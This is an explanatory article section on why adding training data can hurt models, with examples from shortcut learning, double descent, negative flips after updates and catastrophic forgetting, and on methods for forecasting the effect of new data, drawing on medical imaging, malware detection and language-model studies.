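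Choosing examples after looking at the existing data also weakens the mathematical guarantees, even if every label is right. The usual proofs assume that examples arrive independently, and a team breaks that assumption if it copies its night images because it has too few of them. *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (2026) considers a worst case in which an adversary reads the dataset and then chooses correctly labelled examples to add. The best error that a learner can guarantee then grows from order d/n to order (d/n)·log(en/d), where d measures how flexible the class of models is and n is the number of examples. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the logarithm is about 8. Because engineers are not adversaries, the result limits what can be proved but does not predict a loss in practice.

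### A second hospital's X-rays

A medical AI model trained at one hospital often does badly at another, so developers have a good reason to merge data from several hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested models on chest X-ray collections they had not been trained on. For models trained on the PadChest collection, the area under the precision-recall curve dropped by more than 0.5 on two of the others.

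In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding the second hospital's data solves this problem. They used four public collections of 100,000 to 243,000 chest X-rays each and nine labels: seven diseases, "any" of the seven, and "no finding". For each label, they trained one model on data from a single hospital and another on data from that hospital plus a second, then tested both models on unseen images from both hospitals. Twelve ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels gave 108 settings, and they trained three models for each configuration.

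The researchers sorted the test images into four groups, the sick and the healthy patients at each hospital, and recorded the accuracy for the worst group. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings (43%). This is surprising because the test included images from the second hospital, so its data should have been about as useful as added data can be. When the researchers cut the merged data down to the size of the single-hospital data, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of settings, so part of the benefit of merging had come from size alone.

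Compton and colleagues attribute the losses to a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is used. In the MIMIC collection, 6.8% of images are labelled pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in the NIH collection. In a dataset merging the two, MIMIC would supply 68% of the images but about 92% of the pneumonia cases. A network can therefore reduce its training error by recognising the hospital, without learning anything about lungs. Recognising the hospital is also easy. Given only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each image, a network could separate two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy.

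Telling the sources apart solved the problem in the day-and-night example because day and night called for different answers. Here it is harmful, because knowing which hospital a patient is from doesn't help distinguish sick patients from healthy ones within that hospital. A network that uses the shortcut should improve on sick patients at the hospital with more disease and on healthy patients at the other, and get worse on everyone else. Compton and colleagues saw this pattern in 37 of the 47 settings where accuracy fell.

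Some of the loss may arise simply because adding data from a hospital where a disease is rare can make a model less likely to report that disease anywhere. Lowering the decision threshold could correct this without retraining. The models were also far from ready for clinical use, with a median worst-group accuracy of 0.16 for pneumonia. Extra data nearly always helped with detecting an enlarged heart, which is easier to recognise, but seldom helped with pneumonia.

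One remedy is to balance the data by discarding healthy images from the hospital with less disease until the disease is equally common in both. This improved the result in 45 of the 47 harmful settings, but the merged data then beat the single hospital's data in only 33 of them. Balancing can also waste a lot of data, since matching MIMIC's share of pneumonia would mean discarding about 81% of NIH's images. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 settings where merging had helped.

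In a more recent mammography study, adding data worsened performance in a way that a new threshold could not correct. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, started with data from a Canadian screening programme, where suspicious findings are rare. They added abnormal cases from two outside collections and tested on the Canadian programme alone. The AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with one collection, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, the share of suspicious images the model found fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%.

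This experiment made the shortcut unusually easy to learn. Every outside image was abnormal, so a network could label one correctly just by recognising its source. A test of the network's features showed that it could identify the source almost perfectly. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues also trained only the last layer, which left the model little room to adapt. The loss might be smaller if they added healthy outside exams or trained the whole network.

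*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed, 2026) found that merging whole collections of eye photographs made little difference to performance on an unfamiliar collection. The networks had an average AUC of 0.702 after training on one other collection and 0.695 after training on two. With collections of 485 to 705 images and three repeats, the study could easily have missed a small effect in either direction. Changing the colours of each image to match a reference had a larger effect, raising the AUC to 0.755, which suggests that differences in the look of the images were part of the difficulty.

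The million chest X-rays in the pretraining study may have brought such consistent gains partly because pretraining used no disease labels. Without them, a network cannot learn a link between hospital and disease.

Developers can also counter the shortcut during training. *SpurCon* (2026) presents a method that uses a few annotated images to predict which others contain a misleading cue, then uses those predictions in training. The method achieved the highest worst-group accuracy on all the datasets tested, including one of the X-ray collections that Compton and colleagues used. On a collection of skin photographs, an ordinary model had higher average accuracy than SpurCon but zero accuracy for the worst group.

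Adding more negative (healthy) examples can help a model rely less on a misleading cue, but only up to a point. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes a test on tissue images in which the hospital was the misleading cue and there were few positive examples. As negative examples were added, the average accuracy across groups first rose, then fell once they heavily outnumbered the positive ones.

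### Labels that disagree

Datasets from different sources often follow different labelling rules. In the stop-sign project, each box must enclose the whole sign, even where a branch hides part of it. Suppose a new supplier draws boxes around only the visible part. For a sign of 40 by 40 pixels that is half hidden, the two boxes share 800 pixels and together cover 1,600. Their intersection over union is 0.5, which just meets the usual threshold for a match. A detector trained on both sets gets contradictory corrections for similar scenes, and each further batch from the supplier shifts the detector's boxes away from the required size.

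A larger network can reduce its training error here by recognising the supplier's images and learning both rules. But then nobody knows which rule it will apply to images from a new camera.

Ordinary mistakes in the labels can also accumulate. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), researchers taught networks to add numbers, then trained them further on their own answers to new sums. Networks that had scored below 98% on 11-digit sums got worse as the number of self-labelled sums grew from 10,000 to a million. Every network saw the same total number of 11-digit examples, with the smaller sets repeated more often, so the harm seems to have come from a greater variety of wrong answers. A team that lets its current detector label new road footage runs a similar risk.

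The largest of Rahman and colleagues' four collections contained 1,020 eye photographs, but every network performed close to chance on it, even when trained and tested on that collection alone. The researchers used it only for testing in their main experiments. A team that chose its data by quantity would have preferred this collection.

### A peak in the error

More data can hurt even if it comes from the same source and follows the same labelling rules. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, analyses a model that predicts a number from d = 1,000 inputs by giving each input a weight. The true relationship has the same form, plus a little random noise with variance σ² = 0.01. If the true weights have a total squared size of 1 and there are fewer examples than weights, the expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is approximately

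(1 − n/d) + σ²·n/(d − n)

The first term falls as n grows, because the model learns more of the true relationship. The second term comes from the noise and grows without limit as n approaches d. Once n exceeds d, the error is about σ²·d/(n − d), which falls steadily as n increases.

| Training examples | Expected error beyond the noise |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 |
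| 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

Increasing the number of examples from 900 to 990 makes the error about five times as large, as bad as if the model always answered zero. With fewer examples than weights, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and training finds the one with the smallest weights. With exactly 1,000 examples, only one set fits, and it needs very large weights because it has to reproduce the noise as well. Researchers call this sample-wise double descent because the error falls, rises and falls again as data are added.

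Adding data can make a neural network worse when the number of examples is close to the largest number that its training procedure can fit with almost no error. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) calls this limit effective model complexity, and it is a better quantity to compare with the number of examples than the number of weights is. In one experiment, translation models of certain sizes did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000. For image classifiers, extra data often made no difference instead. Wrong labels made the effect stronger.

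Common training practice avoids much of the problem. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, the peak appears in models trained without early stopping or regularization. Early stopping ends training when results on separate data stop improving, and regularization typically penalises large weights. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) also recommends regularization. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that a related peak, which appears as models grow larger, is generally absent from scaling studies of language models and image transformers. The theory is still incomplete. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes exact results for simple models but no full account for deep networks.

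Peaks also seem to be uncommon among simpler learning methods. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) records learning curves on 72 datasets. For two versions of the support vector machine, an older type of classifier, peaks appeared on only 2.8% of the datasets. But one version failed to improve steadily on 61.1% of them, compared with 4.2% for the other, so the choice of method can matter a great deal. If a neural network gets worse after a team adds data, the new data's source and labels are usually more likely causes than a peak.

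### Choosing which sources to add

Shen and colleagues looked for a way to choose data sources before training a full model. They took 12 hospitals from a collection of US intensive-care records and trained models to predict which patients would die. Adding records from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

They advise training a small classifier to distinguish the candidate hospital's records from those of the hospital where the model will work. An average score of about 0.5 on the candidate's records means the classifier can hardly tell the two sets apart, and a score near 1 means they are very different. The team then adds data from the lowest-scoring hospitals first. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.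 A mixture of data from all the hospitals left it at 0.842.

The score can help to rank sources, but it is too rough to predict how much a batch will help. When a model trained at one hospital was used at another, the score's correlation with the change in AUC was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Comparing the patients' age, sex and race gave no significant correlation. The type of model also matters. For a neural network at hospital 443, even data from the three least similar hospitals improved the result slightly.

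The advice to prefer similar sources is compatible with the common advice to collect varied data, because data can be new to a model and still come from the setting where the model will be tested. *HumynexSurg-1* (2026) presents video of liposuction operations for training models to predict the position of the surgeon's hand. When the training data grew from two to twelve recordings from the same sessions, the error in a new session changed little, staying between 11 and 14 pixels. Adding one 2.6-minute recording from the new session reduced the error on that session's other recording from 10.02 to 9.27 pixels.

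*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compared 1,449 methods that AI agents had devised for correcting known failures in language models, such as social bias. For seven kinds of failure, the amount of training data was also a poor guide to a method's score, with correlations between −0.12 and +0.11. The methods differed in other ways as well, so more data might still have improved any one of them.

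The overall AUC is not enough to judge whether an added data source helps a model meet a safety requirement. At hospital 443, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-served group of patients from 0.583 to 0.833. At hospital 199, the same procedure lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500, although the overall AUC improved. Shen and colleagues think small samples are the likely reason, as each hospital had only 400 test patients. A hospital in this position would need more test cases from the affected group to tell whether the new data had made the model less safe for them.

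## Why does retraining change answers nobody meant to change?

A neural network produces all its answers with the same weights, so a training step that corrects one answer can alter others. Training is also partly random, so repeated runs produce models that make different mistakes. A new version may therefore be more accurate overall and still fail on cases the old version got right.

### One set of weights for every answer

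Let f(x) be a model's output for an input x, such as the score it gives an image for "pedestrian", and let L(x) be its loss on that input. A gradient, written ∇, is a list showing how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. A training step on x changes the weights by −η∇L(x), where η is the step size. At any other input x′, the output then changes by about

−η ∇f(x′) · ∇L(x)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The change is large if the step is large, the model was badly wrong on x, and the output at x′ depends strongly on the weights that the step moves. It is zero if the two inputs use different weights or if the products cancel out. This effect also makes training useful, because without it a detector could never recognise a pedestrian who was not in its training data.

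An invented pedestrian detector shows how the effect can do harm. The detector checks an object for an upright shape (weight 0.6), dark surroundings (−0.3) and reflective material (−0.2). It adds up the weights of the features it finds and reports a pedestrian if the total is above 0.5. A person in dark clothes at night has the first two features and scores 0.3, so the detector misses them. A roadside post with a reflector at night has all three and scores 0.1, so the detector correctly ignores it.

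The team now trains the detector on the missed pedestrian, with a target score of 1, a step size of 0.3 and half the squared error as the loss. The pedestrian's score is 0.7 too low, so the step adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to each of the two weights involved, which raises the score by 0.42. The post has the same two features, so its score also rises by 0.42, and the detector now reports a pedestrian there. A reflective sign in daylight has neither feature, so its score doesn't change.

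| Training so far | Pedestrian at night | Reflective post at night |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 (missed) | 0.10 (correct) |
| One step on the pedestrian | 0.72 (correct) | 0.52 (false alarm) |
| Then one step on the post | 0.41 (missed) | 0.05 (correct) |
| Then one more step on each | 0.52 (correct) | 0.04 (correct) |

The step on the post undoes the correction for the pedestrian. After a second pass, the detector gets both right, because the weight for reflective material lets it tell them apart. If the post comes before the pedestrian in training, one pass is enough, with scores of 0.70 and 0.47. But in either order, somebody has to have put the post in the training data. Otherwise the false alarm remains and doesn't show up in the training loss.

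The formula is exact for this simple detector, but for a neural network it is an approximation that holds for one small training step. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on language models that refuse harmless requests, gives a version that it credits to Ren and Sutherland (2024). This version multiplies three factors, which depend on the error at x, how strongly the network's weights link x and x′, and the model's current answer at x′. The approximation error grows with the square of the step size. The link between two inputs depends on the network's own features, so two scenes that look unrelated to an engineer may be closely linked.

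Nobody can check the change for every x′, because there are too many possible inputs. There are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible grey images of just 8 by 8 pixels with 256 levels of brightness. The team can check the images in a test set without the formula by running both versions and comparing their answers, but it will miss unintended changes on other images. Training also takes thousands of steps, and the gradients change after each one.

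Researchers can trace how training examples affect a test case they have already chosen. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) defines the influence of a training example as the total reduction it causes in the loss on one test example, over every training step that used it. Training examples that increase the loss are called "opponents" of the test example. In the invented detector, the pedestrian is an opponent of the post.

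*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) lists this kind of entanglement among the maintenance costs of machine learning and sums it up in the maxim "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In a model with many input features, if the typical values of one feature change, retraining may change the weights of all the others. Adding or removing a feature can do the same. The maxim exaggerates the effect on answers, since most usually stay the same after an update, but the team does not know in advance which ones will change.

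### Many models that fit the data equally well

Suppose a detector has one weight for red and one for octagonal, and every stop sign in its training set is both, while no other object is either. Any two weights that add up to 1 give every stop sign a perfect score. Each training step adds the same amount to both weights, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

If a stop-sign detector's weights for "red" and "octagonal" start at 0.4 and −0.2, training moves them to 0.8 and 0.2. A second detector that starts at −0.2 and 0.4 ends at 0.2 and 0.8. The two get identical results on the training data and on any test data of the same kind, but they differ on a sign that the sun has bleached, which is still octagonal but no longer red. The first detector scores it 0.2 and misses it, while the second scores it 0.8 and finds it. A team that replaced the second detector with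 the first would stop detecting bleached signs, even though the training images were the same.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. They distinguish this from failures caused by a spurious correlation, such as when a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. A second network trained the same way would probably have had the same fault, whereas with underspecification the fault can differ between training runs.

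To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed (the number from which a computer generates the random starting weights). They compared the models on stress tests, which cover behaviour that an ordinary test set does not. A stress test may use subgroups of patients, images from a different instrument, or inputs altered in a way that should leave the answer unchanged. The researchers found evidence of underspecification in all the applications they studied, which included medical imaging and predictions from health records. They recommend testing explicitly for every required behaviour that an ordinary test score doesn't guarantee.

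*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that even a slight change to the data can lead to a network that behaves similarly overall but differs greatly inside, which makes it hard for carmakers to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. Fixing the random seed makes a run easier to repeat, but it does not keep the new weights close to the old ones once the data have changed.

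Differences between models can also be useful. Salay and colleagues suggest running several pedestrian detectors with different designs and training sets, and treating disagreement as a sign that one may have failed.

### Counting the changed answers

A negative flip is a test case that goes from right to wrong when the model is updated, and a positive flip is one that goes from wrong to right. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, and 5% of test cases are positive flips and 3% are negative flips. The cases then divide as follows.

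| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 87% | 3% (negative flips) |
| Old version wrong | 5% (positive flips) | 5% |

If B is the share that both versions get right, P the share of positive flips and N the share of negative flips, the old accuracy is B + N and the new accuracy is B + P. The change in accuracy is therefore

(B + P) − (B + N) = P − N

which is 5% − 3% = 2% here. In a million decisions, the new version corrects 50,000 that were wrong and gets 30,000 wrong that were right. It makes 80,000 errors in total, so more than a third of them are new.

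The overall accuracy of the old and new versions does not show how many answers changed from right to wrong (negative flips). If accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, negative flips could make up anywhere from 0% of cases, if the new version only corrects mistakes, to 8%, if all its errors are new. To find the actual share, a team has to compare the two versions case by case.

The update in the example is worthwhile if a negative flip does as much harm as a positive flip prevents, but not if a negative flip is more than 5/3 (about 1.7) times as important. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, argue that the two often differ in importance. They use an example from Bansal and colleagues (2019), in which drivers learn from experience where they can trust a car's autopilot. An update sent to the car overnight can make that experience misleading. Doctors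 who have learned when to rely on a diagnostic program face the same problem.

Träuble and colleagues turn this into a rule for cases where nobody knows the correct answer. If a negative flip does ten times as much harm as a positive flip does good, the system should replace a stored answer only when the new answer is more than ten times as probable as the old one.

Another reason negative flips worry a safety team is that the engineers responsible for the whole car protect against the detector's known weaknesses, but have no reason to do so for a case that the previous version passed. Where the flips occur also matters, since 3,000 new errors that all involve children at a crossing may be worse than 30,000 spread over all kinds of scene.

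### Flips without any new data

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the negative flip rate, which is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of test cases, as in the example above. Most of the paper's tests used ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a model sorts into 1,000 categories.

Yan and colleagues compared two large networks of the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Yan and colleagues assume that these split evenly into positive and negative flips, so replacing one network with the other would produce negative flips on 5.2% of the images and no gain in accuracy. If the 10.4% counts only images that exactly one of the networks got right, the even split follows from the equal accuracies.

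The next table gives their results for three kinds of update. The positive flips follow from the formula above.

| Difference between old and new network | Old error | New error | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training run only | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Larger network | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
| Twice as many training images per category | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% | 8.91% |

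Doubling the data clearly improved accuracy overall, but for every nine images the new network corrected, it got about four wrong that the old network had classified correctly. These new errors shouldn't all be attributed to the added images, because the networks in the first row were trained on the same data as each other and still produced more negative flips. To measure the effect of the new data, a team would also have to retrain on the old data with a different random start and count the flips.

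Separately trained networks make many of the same errors. If the two networks in the first row erred independently, the expected share of negative flips would be 0.698 × 0.303, or about 21%. The measured share is 6.44%, less than a third of that, because many images are hard for both networks.

Even a much more accurate model can make mistakes that the old one didn't. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early image network, with a much more accurate one, about 3% of the images were negative flips, meaning that the old model classified them correctly and the new one did not. A low flip rate doesn't prove that an update is good, since keeping the old model would produce zero flips.

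Starting from existing weights doesn't prevent negative flips, where a new model gets wrong what the old one got right. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned two networks from the same ImageNet weights on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, and found negative flips on 7.77% of the test images. Flips also occurred when they trained new versions from the old model's weights on enlarged data. They proposed a training method that reduces flips by keeping the new model's outputs close to the old one's where the old one was right.

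### Forgetting and regression

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier ability when a model is trained on new data. The same mechanism causes it when training no longer includes the old examples to counter changes that make the model worse on them. Suppose the team has just corrected the invented detector's error on the pedestrian, who now scores 0.72, and then fine-tunes on the post alone. As training continues, the post's score goes to zero and the pedestrian's falls to 0.37. The detector misses the pedestrian again, although a different set of weights would get both right.

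*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) examines programs that detect malicious apps. Companies have to update these detectors constantly because about 450,000 new malicious programs appear every day, but retraining on everything collected so far soon becomes impractical. Old examples still matter because criminals reuse old malware or alter it slightly.

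Researchers usually measure forgetting as how far accuracy on earlier data has fallen below that of the best previous version. If that was the version just before the update, the drop equals N − P, the negative flips minus the positive ones. Regression counts only the negative flips. Ghiani and colleagues compare two updates with the same forgetting, one with 1 negative flip in 10 samples and the other with 3 in 10. The second must also have two more positive flips, which offset the extra negative ones. A detector can therefore show no forgetting and still miss malware that it used to catch.

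In one experiment, researchers used 75,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious, and updated a small neural network with each new three-month batch. After each update, they tested it on the current and earlier batches. With plain fine-tuning on the newest batch, an average of 3.17% of the malware samples were negative flips at each update, meaning the network had detected them before the update but missed them afterward. Retraining on all the data so far reduced this to 1.16%.

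Three established methods for preventing forgetting did not reduce flips. Their flip rates were between 3.38% and 3.46%, slightly higher than with plain fine-tuning, though the difference is small compared with the variation between results. Two of the methods restrict changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data, and the third stores some old examples and limits updates that would increase the loss on them. All three are designed to preserve average performance on old data, and none specifically protects individual correct answers.

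The rate also depended on the type of model. It was 6.44% for a simpler, linear detector with one of the methods, and 7.08% for a deeper network with plain fine-tuning. Harmless apps flipped much less often, at 0.48% for the small network with plain fine-tuning. These figures are percentages of all malware or all harmless apps in the test, including those the old version got wrong.

Forgetting was far worse when the task kept growing. In another experiment, the network had to name the family a malicious app belonged to, and each of ten training rounds introduced ten new families. With retraining on all the data, accuracy averaged 90.8% and forgetting 2.7 percentage points. With the method that limits harmful updates, accuracy averaged 51.4% and forgetting 62.3 points, even with up to 1,000 stored examples. At each round, an average of 18.9% of the test samples from earlier families were negative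 flips. A loss this large shows up in any test on the old data, but an improved average can hide a 3% flip rate.

### Updates of language models

The most detailed evidence on whether a team could predict individual flips comes from language models. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026), Sheng and Lu compared old and new releases from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma model families. In five of the six pairs, the two releases have roughly comparable ability. The sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, is a much larger jump, and Sheng and Lu treat it separately.

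All the models are small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and none used a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. The results may not apply to larger models or to models that reason first. The releases differ in more than their training data, and some differ in size or design, so the study measures the effect of a whole update.

The six benchmarks cover multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). Each model always chose the most probable next token, meaning a word or part of a word, so its answers did not vary by chance between attempts. In one of the flips, the older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the newer one chose the howler monkey. Another flip involved the weekly income of a teacher who gives five classes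 each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students in each class paying $15 each. The older model correctly answered $7,425, while the newer one answered $2,925, the total for a week with only one weekday.

Sheng and Lu divide the number of negative flips by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives higher rates than Yan and colleagues' measure. In the earlier example, 3% of all cases would be 3.3% of the old model's correct answers. The table shows the programming tasks, where a program counts as correct if it passes prepared tests.

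| Update | HumanEval: flips among old correct answers | Accuracy gain, points | MBPP: flips among old correct answers | Accuracy gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 15 of 125 (12.0%) | 1.2 | 40 of 296 (13.5%) | 2.8 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 17 of 86 (19.8%) | 6.1 | 26 of 257 (10.1%) | 2.2 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 10 of 43 (23.3%) | 13.0 | 17 of 121 (14.0%) | 9.4 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 12 of 115 (10.4%) | 6.1 | 29 of 248 (11.7%) | 8.5 |
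| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 17 of 67 (25.4%) | 18.3 | 24 of 186 (12.9%) | 15.0 |

Every update improved accuracy on both tasks, but each updated model failed on at least a tenth of the programs the old model had got right. The largest gain, Gemma's 18.3 points on HumanEval, came with the highest flip rate in the table. The counts are small, though, so a few programs more or less would noticeably change the HumanEval percentages.

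Rates on the other benchmarks varied widely. Qwen 3 failed only 31 of the 1,196 GSM8K problems that Qwen 2.5 had solved (2.6%), while the updated Mistral model failed 248 of the 449 MATH problems that the earlier version had solved (55.2%), even though its overall score rose by 1.8 points. On GPQA, the new models got between 29% and 47% of the questions that the old models had answered correctly wrong. The models' accuracy there was close to the 25% expected from random guessing, so the earlier correct answers to many of these questions may have been lucky guesses.

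Negative flips may be the hardest cases, which the old model only just got right. Yan and colleagues had found partial support for this in images, where flips tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many cases that did not flip. Sheng and Lu tested the idea by ranking the old model's correct answers from least to most confident and calculating the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen flip has a lower confidence rank than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct.

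For the five main updates, the AUC was between 0.74 and 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, so the answers that flipped there were largely ones the model had been uncertain about. The AUC was between 0.54 and 0.70 on the mathematics benchmarks, and between 0.44 and 0.64 on HumanEval, mostly close to guessing. In programming, a model's confidence in its old answer therefore barely predicts whether an update will change it. Low confidence is only one way to define a hard case, and another definition might explain more of the flips.

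Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal that would warn of flips and that a company could compute while the new model is in use. The simplest is the new model's confidence. Others compare the two versions, such as likelihood drift, which measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. Sheng and Lu checked whether adding each of the other signals to confidence improved the prediction of flips.

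No signal worked best on every task. Confidence was the strongest on multiple-choice questions and usually sufficient on GSM8K. Likelihood drift and a related measure helped more often on MATH and the programming tasks, but not reliably. On HumanEval, adding likelihood drift raised the AUC by 0.215 for the Gemma update and lowered it by 0.112 for the Mistral update. Combining several signals that compare versions rarely worked better than using the best one alone. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that confidence works for multiple-choice questions because the answer is a single choice, whereas a program generated fluently and with high confidence can fail because of one wrong line.

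The better results also depend on knowing which answers the old model got right. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 on the questions the old model answered correctly, but only 0.59 to 0.63 on all questions. After deployment, a company can see that two versions disagree, but it cannot tell a negative flip from a positive one without the correct answer.

To test what such signals could achieve, Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of requests with the highest estimated risk back to the old model. They report three cases, each using a different signal to compare the versions.

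| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired using the comparison signal | Flips repaired using confidence | Change in accuracy with the comparison signal, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 |

Choosing requests at random would have repaired about 10% of the flips, so the comparison signals did better than chance. But sending a request back to the old model also gives up any improvement the new model made on it. In the Llama case, doing so repaired 8 of the 26 flips but would have lost about as many correct new answers. In the Gemma case, it repaired 5 of 17 flips, for a net gain of about three problems out of 164. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a company that had to choose beforehand might do worse. The company would also have to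 keep the old model running and would need both models' internal probabilities to compare them on each request.

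## Can the effect of new data be predicted before training?

Researchers can predict some effects of new training data, but rarely as precisely as a safety requirement needs. Under favourable conditions, they can rank datasets by the average result each will give, or estimate how the loss on one test case will change. They are much less able to predict which questions a model will get wrong after an update that it previously got right. Training has also changed language models in ways that had little to do with the apparent subject of the data.

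A reliable forecast would save rounds of training and show a team which old tests to repeat first. There are four main ways to make one.

| Method | What it takes in | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | One trained model and its training data | Change in loss on a single test case if one example is added or removed |
| Datamodels | Results of many training runs on different subsets of the data | Output on a single test case for a new subset |
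| Small trial runs | Candidate datasets and a smaller model | Which dataset will give the large model the best average score |
| Scaling laws for mixtures | Results of small runs with different mixtures | Average loss for a given mixture, model size and amount of data |

A forecast of the average is not enough for most safety requirements, so a team usually needs forecasts for particular cases as well.

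### Influence functions

Koh and Liang derive the formula for machine-learning models in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Suppose training on n examples has found the weights with the lowest average loss. Adding another copy of an example z then changes the loss on a test case t by about

−(1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

and removing z has the opposite effect. The two gradients play the same part as in the formula for a single training step in the previous section. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse turns the effect of one step into the effect of training all the way to the new minimum.

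The formula can be checked by hand on the one-number model trained on 900 day images and 100 night images. The model's weight is 0.1, H is 2, and the gradient is 0.2 on a day image and −1.8 on a night image. For one extra night image, the formula predicts that the day error will rise by 0.00018 and the night error will fall by 0.00162, both within half a percent of the true change. For 800 extra night images, multiplying these changes by 800 gives a day error of 0.154 and a night error of −0.486. The true value is 0.25 for both, so the formula underestimates the harm to the day images, and its night error is impossible because a squared error cannot be negative. The formula describes small changes, and a batch of data that a team collects to correct a failure is often not small.

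That model meets all the formula's assumptions. The loss must be twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction and has a single lowest point, and H must be positive definite. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), deep networks generally violate these assumptions, and training settings also affect the estimates' accuracy. For a network with 10 million weights, H would have 100 trillion entries, so researchers avoid calculating its inverse directly. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) describes the usual shortcut, which computes only the product of the inverse and a gradient.

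*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) compares estimated and actual changes in loss from removing training examples. The two were significantly correlated only in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and the correlation fell sharply as the number of weights increased.

### Learning from many retraining runs

*Datamodels* (2022) uses a more laborious method. The researchers train a model on a random subset of the training data and record its output on one test image. After repeating this many times with different subsets, they use linear regression to give each training example a value for that image. To forecast the output of a model trained on a new subset, they add up the values of the examples in it.

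On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, these sums matched the results for unseen subsets almost perfectly. Each result was an average over 100 models trained on the same subset, so the match is less informative for a team that will release only one model. A forecast of the average cannot be used to predict which images will be classified differently merely because of a new training run, as some were in Yan and colleagues' tests.

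The method also takes a lot of compute, which *DsDm* (2024) attributes to collecting the training runs. It covers only examples already in the pool. A team could use it to estimate what would happen without some of its foggy images, but to learn about new foggy images, it would have to add them to the pool and train many models with and without them, which is the retraining that the forecast was meant to avoid.

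*MAGIC* (2025) forecasts the behaviour of one specific model. It calculates a gradient through the entire training procedure to estimate how slightly changing the weight of each training example would affect a test case. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one such calculation takes about as much compute as training the model. The result can then be used to forecast the effect of removing any subset of the training data. When the researchers removed random 1% subsets from the data for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a small language model, the correlation between forecast and actual test loss was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

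This is the best recent result for single test cases, but the test was easy. A random 1% of the data has roughly the same mix as the rest, whereas a batch collected after a failure shifts the mix in one direction. A high correlation also shows only that the forecasts rise and fall with the loss, while a safety engineer needs to know whether the answer will still be right.

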